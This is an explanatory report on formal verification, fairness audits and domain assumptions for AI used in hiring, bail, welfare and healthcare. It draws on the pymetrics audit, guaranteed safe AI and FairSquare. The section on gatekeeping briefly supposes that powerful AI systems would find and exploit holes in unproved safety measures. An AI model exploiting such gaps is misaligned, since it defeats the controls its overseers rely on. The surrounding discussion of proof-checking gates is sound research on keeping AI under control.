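# Can Technical Means Alone Make AI Safe in Justice, Healthcare, Hiring and Welfare? What Formal Verification Can and Cannot Show

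## The question, the positions and the basic terms

Courts, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use AI systems to help decide whom to release before trial, which patients to offer extra care, which applicants to interview and which benefit claims to investigate. Most of these systems are predictive models, which are programs fitted to past records that give each new person a score or a category. Engineers can make such programs more dependable by testing them, correcting their data and monitoring their outputs, and for some programs they can prove mathematically that a stated property always holds. Computer scientists, lawyers and safety engineers disagree about how far these methods go towards making the systems safe for the people being assessed. Much of the disagreement is about what managers, regulators, appeal bodies and those who decide whether to use a system must contribute.

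### A hiring tool that passes its tests

The screening tool that the startup pymetrics sold to employers is a useful case because the company let outside researchers read its code. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool works. An employer picks employees who do a job well, typically 50 to 100 of them, and they play twelve short online games based on psychological studies. pymetrics then trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, to distinguish these employees' play from that of people in its own database. Job applicants play the same games, and the classifier scores them by how closely their play resembles that of the good employees. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that employers typically reject applicants whom the tool does not recommend, and that no human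 is likely to consider them.

Before a model goes into use, pymetrics tests it against the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in U.S. guidelines on discrimination in hiring. The rule compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get through. If 60% of one group pass and 45% of another, the impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is below four fifths. Under guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the responsible federal agency, it also matters whether chance could explain the gap. Bommasani and colleagues describe the test, which divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error and checks whether the result is at least 1.96. In this example, the result is about 3.7 with 300 applicants in each group, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but only about 1.2 with 30 in each, so chance could explain the gap. pymetrics runs its own check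 on a set of past players, usually more than 10,000, who have stated their race and gender, and it doesn't deploy a model if none passes.

Wilson and colleagues audited this process in the summer of 2020. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, which received the money before they delivered any findings. Four pymetrics staff co-authored the paper. The auditors found that the code applied the rule correctly and did not train on race or gender. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by feeding the code doctored data, but failed.

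The tool therefore does what its maker claims, at least before deployment, but it may still harm applicants. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule. They did not ask whether the games measure any ability or whether that ability is relevant to the job, and they did not comment on the ethics of selecting people this way. A tool that recommended applicants by tossing a coin would pass given enough applicants, because every group would have nearly the same selection rate, but its recommendations would give the employer no information about anyone. U.S. guidelines have a separate standard for this. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) explains that they treat validity as the gold standard, meaning that a test result should provide meaningful information about the candidate as an employee, for example by correlating with later sales figures.

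The audit also left out combinations of race and gender. Suppose that 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and that the tool selects 40, 60, 60 and 40 of them. Men, women, white applicants and Black applicants then all have a selection rate of 50%, and every impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet the tool selects Black women at two thirds the rate of Black men. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that such ratios also cannot explain an individual rejection, because they are defined over populations. A rejected applicant may also get the same result again, because pymetrics stores the game data and uses them for any further application within 330 days.

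An employer's lawyers could call this tool safe if it meets the legal standard for fairness. Trindel, one of the pymetrics co-authors, says compliance experts consider a hiring procedure fair only if it is free of disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, and of disparate impact, where a neutral-looking procedure produces substantially different outcomes for protected groups. An applicant who could do the job well but never gets an interview has a different complaint, which even a perfect impact ratio would not resolve. This report therefore uses "safe" in a wider sense. A system is safe if its use in its actual setting does not do people serious harm that someone could have avoided, including unjust refusals. People will disagree about which refusals are unjust, and that disagreement is a large part of the difficulty.

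### Proof, purpose and setting

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. For the pymetrics models, it would be roughly that no group's selection rate falls below 0.8 of the highest group's rate on the test population at the usual cut-off scores. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies its specification in every case that the model of the system allows. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, contrast this with testing. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and examines the outputs, whereas a proof covers the program's behaviour under all conditions. For example, a tester might change the race field on a million applications and see no change in the result, but a proof that the program never reads the field, directly or indirectly, would make those trials unnecessary.

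The auditors of pymetrics read code and attacked it, but they did not produce a proof in this sense. A proof would have missed whatever the specification left out. It would also have rested on domain assumptions, which are statements about the world outside the system that a proof takes as given. Two examples are that people report their race correctly and that the past players are a good population model, a probability distribution that stands for the people who will apply.

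Validation is the check that the specified system is the one people need. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use the usual engineering distinction, in which verification checks whether we built the system right and validation checks whether we built the right system. The coin-tossing recruiter passes verification against the four-fifths rule but fails validation. Usage varies a little. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, also counts justifications weaker than proof as verification.

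A sociotechnical system is the technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives around it. Technical means are measures that engineers apply to the model, its data or its software, such as proofs, tests, debiasing, filters and monitoring code. Non-technical safeguards apply to people and institutions, and include human review, appeal, outside audit, liability and the decision not to deploy. The two are often hard to separate. At pymetrics, the software allowed a data scientist to upload a model without checking it for bias, so the technical guarantee depended on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second data scientist who reviewed the answers.

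For a rejected applicant, the important safeguards are the ones that give somebody the power to hold the people who run the tool accountable. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls an agent accountable to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, if the forum can demand information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Software can supply the information, for instance through a log that nobody can alter afterwards, but it cannot supply a forum with these powers.

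### One table and the rates in it

Much of the later evidence depends on a few rates that people easily confuse. In an example with invented numbers, a welfare office checks 1,000 claims with a program that flags those likely to contain an overpayment.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No overpayment | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

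This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome the program predicts, here 200 / 1,000 = 20%. The selection rate is the share of the group that the program flags, 300 / 1,000 = 30%. The false positive rate is the share of people without an overpayment whom the program flags, 120 / 800 = 15%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who have no overpayment, 120 / 300 = 40%.

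Both figures are correct, but they matter to different people. A claimant without an overpayment has a 15% chance of being flagged. A caseworker who opens a flagged file should expect to find nothing wrong in four cases out of ten, which is a good reason not to freeze payments on the flag alone. The overall accuracy of 86% (the 180 and the 680 together) shows neither figure. In hiring, the program selects people for something they want, so the harm falls on different people. A false positive is a recommended applicant who does the job badly, and the person with a grievance is the capable applicant in the "not flagged" column.

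Group fairness requires a chosen rate to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. The four-fifths rule is a version of it for selection rates. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar decisions. A group requirement can use any of the rates above, though theorems show that some of the choices conflict. Filling in the table also requires knowing which claims actually contain an overpayment, and in practice the office may know this only for the claims it has investigated.

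### Four positions

The strongest position is that technical means are enough, so a system needs nothing more if engineers get the specification and the proof right. No one cited here holds this position without qualification. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) come closest in *Provably safe systems*, although they write about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans), not hiring or welfare. They argue that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of such systems. They think physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely, and that hardware could block any program that lacks a proof of compliance. Yet they want humans to keep writing the specification, and they imagine society agreeing on the safety standards, much as it does for new drugs. They also concede that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first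 company to build a superintelligence captures its national government.

Both men also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees and treats the problem as both technical and societal. Tegmark later helped to coordinate the writing of the *Singapore Consensus*, which describes technical solutions for general-purpose AI as "necessary but not sufficient". So the unqualified position may have no serious defender in print, but an office that buys a certified product and changes nothing else acts as if it were true.

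A more modest claim is that technical means suffice for properties that society has already specified. Kroll and colleagues make this claim most clearly in their 2016 article. Their main example is procedural regularity, which means that an authority announced its rules and applied them consistently in each decision. An agency can fix its rule before any applications arrive and publish a cryptographic commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope that nobody can swap later. The agency can then prove that a given decision followed from that rule without revealing the rule or anyone's private data. The same tools work for some substantive requirements, such as blindness to race in lending. But Kroll and colleagues add that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, since an agency could also apply a cruel rule consistently.

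The third position holds that technical means are necessary but not sufficient. Kroll and colleagues argue for it in their 2026 paper, which draws on the study of industrial disasters. They write that good benchmark scores for fairness or robustness are properties of a component and do not establish safety on their own, because accidents can happen while every component meets its specification. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* similarly argues that algorithms can make employment fairer, but only with meaningful standards, and that audits alone will not produce accountability.

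Joshua Kroll is the first author of both the 2016 and the 2026 papers, and the two are compatible. The earlier one concerns properties that somebody has written down, while the later one concerns the safety of the whole arrangement in which the program is used. People still disagree about how much of the harm they fear from these systems can be written down in advance. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) warns that technical remedies may not work properly if they leave out the social components and the way the parts adapt to each other. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) goes further and objects to treating fairness as a verifiable system property at all, arguing that this values only what engineers can codify and test. A defender of verification can fairly reply that an employer can evade a vague standard more easily than a precise one. "Necessary but not sufficient" is also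 easy to agree with, but it is not very informative until somebody shows which additional safeguards work and how well.

Finally, some people hold that certain uses of AI should not be built at all. They object to the use itself, so a better model would not answer the objection. This differs from withholding a model that failed its tests, as pymetrics does when none complies with the four-fifths rule. Someone might say, for instance, that no employer should reject applicants because of how they play a game, even if selection rates were equal across groups. Anyone who supports a statutory ban on a use holds some version of this position, but none of the authors cited here argues for one. Kroll and colleagues (2016) expressly decline to advocate forbidding any approach for any specific problem, and they regard the choice to field an uninterpretable system as a design decision like others. The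 position limits the other three, since proofs, audits and appeals all presuppose that the use is worthwhile.

### Why the comparison with aircraft is imperfect

Supporters of verification can point to its use in aviation and industrial control. Kroll and colleagues noted that both industries had adopted it by 2016, while healthcare had made little use of it. Cost and habit may explain some of the lag. But a bail decision or a benefit check also differs from a flight control program in ways that further work on proofs would not change.

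One difference from aviation is that people dispute the goal. Everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash, but people disagree about how many defendants a court should detain to prevent one further crime, or whether an employer owes anything to a capable applicant who does badly on a game-based test. Another difference is that the program gets its information about outcomes from institutions' records. An altimeter can be wrong, but its reading comes from a physical measurement. A court's records show arrests, not crimes, and an employer's records show which workers managers rated highly. A recorded measure used in place of the outcome of interest is called a proxy label. A well-known example is the use of healthcare cost in place of health need.

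People also react to the system, unlike the air around a wing. As the 2016 article observes, consumers who understand a credit score have good reason to change its inputs. The score may then reveal less about their credit risk. Sometimes a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, a defendant whom a court detains because of a high risk score may lose his job, and with it a reason to avoid crime.

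The contrast is one of degree, though. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles, which would undermine safety figures from earlier test drives. Aircraft safety has also always depended on more than software. Kroll and colleagues (2026) describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem of the 737 MAX-8, before the fatal accidents that grounded the fleet.

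### The kinds of evidence

No single method can decide between these positions. Researchers can use conceptual argument to identify what a proof leaves open, but not to measure how often the gap matters. Proofs of fairness and robustness establish definite properties of a program, given assumptions about the people it will be applied to. Impossibility theorems show that no software can meet certain combinations of demands, and tests of formal specifications show what is lost when someone translates a legal rule into logic. Studying the human side requires other methods. Experimenters can give AI advice to judges, clinicians and recruiters and record what they do with it, usually under artificial conditions. Researchers who observe systems in real use see actual outcomes but have less control over the causes. Case reports and accident investigations can trace one failure closely but not show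 how often such failures occur. Studies of audits, human review, appeal and bans matter as much to critics of technical assurance as to its defenders, because non-technical safeguards can also fail.

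## What a proof about a program says about the world

A proof about a bail tool covers the program but not the people the court might detain. Engineers worked out a one-line relation between a program and the world outside it long before courts bought risk scores. They needed it because software for telephones and aircraft also has to produce effects outside the computer.

### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

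Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed the idea in the 1990s and gave it a mature form in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Engineers often write it as

W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which describes how things should be in the world once the system is in use. S is the specification, which describes only what the system does at its boundary with the world. W stands for the domain assumptions, which describe how the world behaves regardless of the system. The sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S together. In *No More Garbage In*, a lecture on checking formal models, Zave and Nelson (2023) add that the programmer must produce a program that implies S. Verification establishes that it does. Deriving R from W and S is a separate task that belongs to validation.

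The requirements, R, don't have to mention a computer. Zave writes of the 1997 paper that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements.

Daniel Jackson's *A new way to think about specifications* (2018) gives a simplified account of the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The braking system was required to be disabled exactly when the aircraft was in the air. Software cannot observe whether an aircraft is in the air, so the designers had it check for pulses from the turning wheels and disable the system when there were none. This works if the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is on the ground. At Warsaw the wheels slid on the wet runway without turning properly, so the software disabled the braking system, as its specification required, even though the aircraft was on the ground.

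A bail tool has many more assumptions of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court buys a program to score how likely defendants are to miss a hearing. The court wants at most 10% of the people it releases on the program's recommendation to miss one, and that is R. S states that the program computes the score from five recorded fields by a published formula, and recommends release exactly when the score is below a cut-off. An engineer can prove that the code does this for every possible record. To get from there to R, somebody has to add at least these assumptions:

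| Domain assumption | Who can make it true |
|---|---|
| The record of past missed hearings is complete and belongs to the right person | Police and court clerks |
| Of the people now arrested who score below the cut-off, at most 10% would miss a hearing if released | Nobody alone; it depends on defendants and their circumstances |
| Judges release the people whom the program recommends, or a typical selection of them | Judges |
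| Defendants learn the date and can get to the courthouse | The court, defence lawyers, defendants |

S implies that only people below the cut-off get a recommendation. At most 10% of such people would miss a hearing, and the judges release a typical selection of them, so at most about 10% of those released will miss one. The 10% figure came from past cases in which the court kept its files and told people their dates, so the accurate records and the notices support using it here.

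Suppose the court releases 1,000 people on the program's recommendation and 80 of them miss a hearing. The court then stops sending reminders to save money, and 150 of the next 1,000 miss a hearing. The code has not changed and the proof is still valid, but the court no longer gets the result it wanted.

The requirement is also too weak, because a program that never recommended release would satisfy it. Nobody would miss a hearing after being recommended for release. The court therefore needs a second requirement, that it should not detain people who would have turned up. But nobody can observe whether a detained person would have turned up, so the court cannot check this second requirement from its own files, whatever its engineers prove about the program.

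Even the words in R require judgement. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for a software course, takes from the 1997 paper the idea of a designation, an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the environment. "Missed hearing" needs a designation because it might or might not include a defendant who arrived an hour late, was in hospital or was in another county's jail. A clerk decides such cases, and the formal reasoning starts from the clerk's record.

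Zave and Nelson also require W and S to be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction. Assumptions about people can easily break this rule. A vendor might argue that the tool will reduce detention because judges follow it, and that it is safe because judges correct its mistakes. These two assumptions cannot both be true if the tool ever makes a mistake that a judge would correct.

### How experts lose track of the world

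Specialists can miss an assumption, and Zave and Nelson give an example in which they did so themselves. A program in network equipment must check whether a minimum time has passed since some event. In their simplified version, the clock counts from 0 to 255 and then restarts, the minimum is 64 ticks, and the wait begins when the clock reads 128. After 64 ticks the clock reads 192, a difference of 64, so the program correctly treats the wait as long enough. After 288 ticks the clock has restarted and reads 160. The difference is now 32, so the program wrongly treats the wait as too short.

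A verification tool had accepted this program as correct. The formal model described what happens when a data packet arrives, but not the passage of time between packets, which happens outside the program. The missing assumption was that the wait between packets is always shorter than a full cycle of the clock. Once the model included the clock's ticking, the tool could not complete the proof without that assumption.

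Their other example is Chord, a method that lets millions of computers form a network with almost no central administration. The researchers who introduced it in 2001 advertised its "provable correctness". Zave later analysed a small formal model of Chord and found that the original version was incorrect even with simple bugs fixed, and that each of the seven properties its designers claimed would always hold could fail.

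She then proved a repaired version correct, but only on the assumption that failures never leave a computer without a working neighbour to pass messages to. She accepted this assumption because, if it turns out to be false in some network, an administrator can give each computer more backups or make repairs more frequent. A person therefore keeps the domain assumption true. In the bail example, that person would be whoever watches the rate of missed hearings and has the authority to bring back the reminders.

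Zave and Nelson conclude that when experts make mistakes in formal methods, faulty domain knowledge is almost always the cause. They base this on experience rather than a count of cases, but it is plausible, since checking a proof by computer does not reveal that a relevant fact about the world, such as how a clock behaves, was left out.

### The dispute of 1979 to 1988

Computer scientists argued over this gap before anyone wrote the formula. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, find the mistakes and use the result elsewhere, not just because someone has written a proof. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to read, so such proofs would never earn that kind of trust. They also doubted that anyone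 could write full specifications for large programs whose users keep changing their minds.

Defenders of verification were furious. Edsger Dijkstra, one of its founders, called an earlier version of the article a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, still complains that the article set computer science back by decades. Letting a computer check every step is a good technical answer to the point about unread proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, so people can understand the checker and leave the proof unread.

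That answer does not help with specifications. Someone still has to read S and R and check that they describe what was wanted. For a bail tool, the readers should include judges, defence lawyers and legislators, few of whom read formal logic. The slow process of criticism that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis admired in mathematics now has to be applied to the statement of what the proof should establish, instead of to the proof.

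*The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) opens with an incident in 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith argued that a program never deals with the world directly. It works through a model that people have built, and every model leaves things out. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with its specification, and both are written in the model's terms. A program can therefore be proved correct even if the model omits something important, such as the rising moon.

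James Fetzer made the more sweeping claim in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that nobody can prove how a machine will behave. He argued that proofs apply to abstract objects such as algorithms, whereas a running computer is a physical thing whose behaviour one can only predict from evidence. A group of computer scientists protested in the same journal that he was attacking a claim nobody in the field made, because every verification is relative to a model of the programming language and the machine.

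Both sides had a point, but Fetzer's matters less for courts and welfare offices. His argument applies to any engineering calculation, including structural calculations for bridges, which are still useful. Chips nearly always do what their designers intended. Smith's gap between model and world is much wider in these settings, because the model has to include judges, employers and claimants, and its assumptions about them may be false in another town.

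### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", an ambitious attempt to include the world in the proof. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including how uncertain the modellers are. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. It can describe outcomes in the world, so it is closer to R than to S in the formula above. A verifier then proves that the system meets the safety specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. Dalrymple and colleagues include the world model because without one, engineers can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, and they often want to verify how those outputs affect people.

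A proof that a plan is safe "relative to the world model" guarantees safety in reality only if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate in a footnote that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong in any week, the guaranteed probability of safety over a year is 0.99⁵², or about 59%, even though the proof contains no error. For a court, someone would also have to estimate the 1% figure.

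"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models by how much safety each kind would provide, from having no explicit model, through causal models audited by human experts, to models proved to be faithful simplifications of physics. It acknowledges that one system may need a mixture, and that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as sensors. One example is an AI system for medical diagnosis. Its specification covers precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, and its world model covers the human body and environmental causes of disease. The model does not include the doctor who may ignore the recommendation or the patient who cannot afford the drug, and adding them would mean modelling human conduct.

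Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the world model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them. This is sensible for a pedestrian near an autonomous car, because the car can drive slowly enough to be safe whichever way the pedestrian steps. It works badly for the bail tool, because no program can guarantee that the court avoids needless detention if the judge's possible behaviours include detaining everybody. To get a proof, the engineer has to assume that no judge behaves that way.

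They answer the general complaint that world models are unrealistic by pointing out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They also want society to settle the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation. For courts and welfare offices, having the assumptions stated openly may be more useful than the proofs. A defence lawyer who has the table of assumptions from the bail example can ask the court for its figures on overrides and undelivered notices, which is hard to do when a vendor says only that the tool is accurate.

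### A gate in front of the machine

In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that many papers claim too much for formal verification. He likes the method and maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software. But he said that even a small modern AI model has a few billion numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and that simplifying the task by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant. He also said that anyone who proves a system safe relative to a model of the world must then convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He welcomed AI that writes verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

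Omohundro answered him in an online comment. He argues that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit whatever holes it has, though he does not claim that proofs make safety easy. He agrees that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are probably too large for proofs about their weights to be practical. He proposes putting a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world. The system can compute its answer in any way, but it has to submit a proof along with it, and the gatekeeper lets the answer through only if the proof is valid. The gatekeeper can be simple, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

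On the complexity of the world, Omohundro replies that engineers don't analyse whatever happens to exist. They design things so that they can be confident of their safety, and choose criteria they can check. Hatfield-Dodds had mocked the idea of a DNA synthesiser that proves each sequence harmless to humans, which he thought would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro says he and Tegmark never proposed this. They assumed a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, so the machine would only have to refuse everything else. That is a fair defence of their joint paper, but the guaranteed safe AI proposal, which Omohundro also co-wrote, does describe a system that would verify whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set bound.

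Only part of this carries over to decisions about people. Designing for verification helps with S. A court can choose a score that adds up a few points instead of a neural network, and an engineer can then verify the entire program. An agency can also redesign some of its own procedures, for example by requiring a notice of the hearing before any score is issued. But it cannot control how defendants behave, and no engineering handbook lists how often judges in a new county will override a recommendation.

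Coarse criteria work less well because they depend on a safe fallback. When the DNA machine refuses a harmless sequence, a laboratory loses some time. When a welfare office refuses a valid claim, a family may be unable to pay its rent. When a court refuses release, the defendant goes to jail, and there is no list of people whom it is safe to detain. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in autonomous cars. Switching off the controller in traffic would be dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. An office has to decide which of its states to treat as safe, which means deciding whose losses count for more.

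Once the office has decided which state is safe, a gate can be very useful. If the office treats continued payment as the safe state, engineers could verify that the software never stops a payment unless a named caseworker has signed the decision and the claimant's time to reply has passed. The gate checks only documents and dates, so it does not need to predict anything about the claimant. It also does not check whether the caseworker read the file before signing. The guarantee is narrow but valuable, and it resembles the procedural regularity that Kroll and colleagues defended in 2016.

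Omohundro goes further in a comment on self-driving cars, asking for formal models of every level that affects safety, including road rules and laws, with certificates that a machine can check. This may be partly feasible for traffic, since a speed limit is a number. A rule that a court should detain somebody only when it is "necessary" is harder to formalize, because lawyers are supposed to argue over what counts as necessary in each case.

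He also expects AI systems to make theorem proving easy and widely available. If he is right, a vendor could verify every release of its software, and some of the bugs that now reach courts and hospitals would disappear. But the proofs would not show whether notices reach defendants. The *Singapore Consensus* treated verification of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, as a research priority in 2025, so its contributors evidently thought engineers could not yet provide it. Easier proofs could change that faster for gates and other software around such models than for the weights, which even Omohundro does not expect to verify.

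### Five abstraction traps

Programmers work by abstraction, describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps that people can fall into when they use this approach to build fair systems. A better specification would help with some of the examples below much more than with others.

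In the framing trap, the designer models too little of the system that the social criterion applies to. Suppose a bail tool recommends release for 70 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, and judges reject 10% of those recommendations in the first group and 30% in the second. The tool's recommendations are equal, but the court releases 63 people from the first group and 49 from the second. Engineers can fix much of this by applying the requirement to releases instead of recommendations and adding the override rates to W, if someone measures them.

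The portability trap, which is the reuse of a system in a setting it wasn't designed for, can also be repaired. A hospital might build a tool on records from a city, where people who rarely see a doctor tend to be healthy. In a remote district, people may rarely see a doctor because the clinic is two hours away. If the original hospital had written down, as part of W, the assumption that visits reflect need, a buyer could check it before relying on the scores, even if nobody had proved anything about the tool.

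The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of a social concept, even though that meaning may depend on procedure and context and be open to dispute. For example, welfare rules sometimes depend on whether two people live together as a couple. A tribunal may listen to both people and weigh how they share money, meals and childcare, while a program could count the months they have shared an address. The program's specification would be correct by definition if a legislature adopted that count as the rule, but an engineer who adopts it without asking has changed the law for the claimants affected.

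The ripple effect trap concerns how a new tool changes the people and organisations around it. A judge who sees a risk score at the top of every file may come to see bail mainly as a prediction and give less weight to the fact that a defendant cares for a small child. Modellers can include such a reaction in W if they foresee it. More often they will learn of it after the tool is in use, so the remedy is to keep monitoring the tool's effects and be willing to withdraw it.

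Finally, the solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best answer may not involve the technology. A court with many missed hearings might do better with text-message reminders, or with evening sessions for people who cannot leave work. A specification of a risk score will not include these alternatives, because whoever writes it has already decided to use a risk score. A requirement in Zave and Jackson's sense is more helpful because it is about the world and does not mention a machine. A court that first writes down "at most 10% of released defendants miss a hearing" can compare the risk score with the reminders before buying anything.

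### What argument alone can settle

None of these arguments relies on data, and some of their conclusions are logically certain. If S describes only the program and R describes what happens to defendants, then R does not follow from S unless W connects them, and better proof techniques will not change that. Defenders of verification accept this, including Dalrymple and colleagues and the computer scientists who answered Fetzer. So a vendor who offers a proof as evidence that a court's decisions will be safe should also give the court a list of the assumptions behind that claim.

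Logic cannot show whether the listed assumptions are true. Judges in one county may follow the tool in 95% of cases while judges in the next ignore it, and the formula is the same for both. Logic also cannot show that a court would do better without the software. A judge who decides alone also relies on incomplete records and on beliefs, usually unwritten, about who will turn up in court.

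## Proofs of fairness and robustness

Nobody can prove that a hiring program treats two groups equally without first assuming something about the people in them. Researchers who verify decision programs put this assumption into a population model, from which a computer can draw any number of imaginary applicants. The model belongs to W in Zave and Jackson's formula, but it is precise enough to calculate with. In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) argued that a tool could use such a model to prove or disprove a program's fairness, much as existing tools prove that a program never divides by zero. They named their tool FairSquare, and in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) they explained in full how it works and tested it.

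### A hiring program and its applicants

FairSquare needs a decision program, a population model and a fairness property. The program in the standard example hires anyone from a top-five college. It also hires anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5, so an applicant from the 20th-ranked college needs more than 15 years of experience. The program never reads the applicant's ethnicity.

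In the population model, college rank follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and experience follows one with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. The model assigns about 16% of applicants to a minority and adds 5 to their rank number, which means that they tend to come from lower-ranked colleges. This is a toy model, in which about 2% of applicants have negative years of experience. The property is

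Pr[hired | minority] / Pr[hired | majority] > 0.9

This resembles the four-fifths rule with a stricter threshold, but it compares probabilities under the model instead of rates counted in a set of records.

FairSquare then translates both programs into logic. The decision program becomes "hired if and only if rank ≤ 5 or experience − rank > −5". The population model becomes "if minority, rank = drawn rank + 5; otherwise, rank = drawn rank". Together, they form one formula about three random numbers, which stand for ethnicity, drawn rank and experience. Each imaginary applicant is a point in a three-dimensional space, and the majority applicants whom the program hires fill a region of it. The probability that an applicant is in the majority and gets hired is the volume of that region, with each part weighted by how common its applicants are.

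### Filling the region with boxes

The program compares experience with rank, so the region has a slanting edge, and the weighted volume of such a shape is hard to compute exactly. The weight of a box with sides parallel to the axes is easy to compute because the model draws its numbers independently, which makes the weight the product of the probabilities along each side.

Two boxes give a lower limit on the share of majority applicants hired. The program hires everyone with a rank of 10 or better and more than 5 years of experience, who make up 6.7% × 84.1% = 5.6% of the majority. It also hires everyone ranked between 10 and 20 with more than 15 years, who make up 24.2% × 15.9% = 3.8%. The boxes do not overlap, so the program hires at least 9% of the majority. A third box gives an upper limit. The program rejects everyone ranked worse than 20 with 15 years or less, who make up 58%, so it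 hires at most 42%. Further boxes narrow the range towards the exact figure, 18.6%.

FairSquare finds the boxes with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The solver returns the corners of a box in which every point satisfies the hiring formula. FairSquare adds the weight of that box to the total and prevents later boxes from overlapping it. To steer the solver towards common kinds of applicant, FairSquare approximates each bell curve with a rough staircase. A poor approximation slows the search but cannot make the bounds wrong. FairSquare stops once the possible values of the hiring ratio all lie above 0.9, which proves the property, or all lie below it, which disproves it.

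### One program, several populations

FairSquare disproves the property for the example. Albarghouthi and colleagues attribute this to the weight that the program gives to college rank, so they multiply experience by five before subtracting the rank, and the changed program passes. They report only these verdicts. The hiring rates below are hand calculations from the normal distributions, and the last two rows are this report's additions to the example.

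| Program | Minority's rank gap | Majority hired | Minority hired | Ratio | 0.9 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 18.6% | 9.0% | 0.48 | Fails |
| Experience × 5 | 5 | 86.8% | 82.4% | 0.95 | Passes |
| Experience × 5 | 10 | 86.8% | 77.1% | 0.89 | Fails |
| Experience × 5, higher bar | 5 | 18.6% | 13.4% | 0.72 | Fails |

The second and third rows concern the same program and differ only in the assumed gap between the groups' college ranks. The verdict changes once that gap passes about nine places. If an employer's applicants had a gap of ten, the proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to them. How much this matters depends on the threshold, since the program would satisfy the four-fifths rule until the gap reached about 16.

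As the last row shows, the property does not take into account how many people the program hires. The repaired program hires 87% of the majority, up from 18.6%, and a program that hires nearly everyone has little room to treat groups differently. If the employer has a fixed number of jobs and raises the bar until it hires 18.6% of the majority again, the ratio drops to 0.72, so about half of the improvement over the original 0.48 came from hiring almost everybody. A ratio of 0.72 fails even the four-fifths rule.

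In their main test of FairSquare, Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 small programs on a census dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000, and imagined an employer using them to set salaries. They added two versions altered to favour women, and paired each of the 13 programs with each of three population models fitted to the same dataset. A pair counted as fair if women's chance of the high salary was more than 0.85 times men's. FairSquare proved 21 of the 39 pairs fair and 11 unfair, and did not settle the other seven within its 15-minute time limits.

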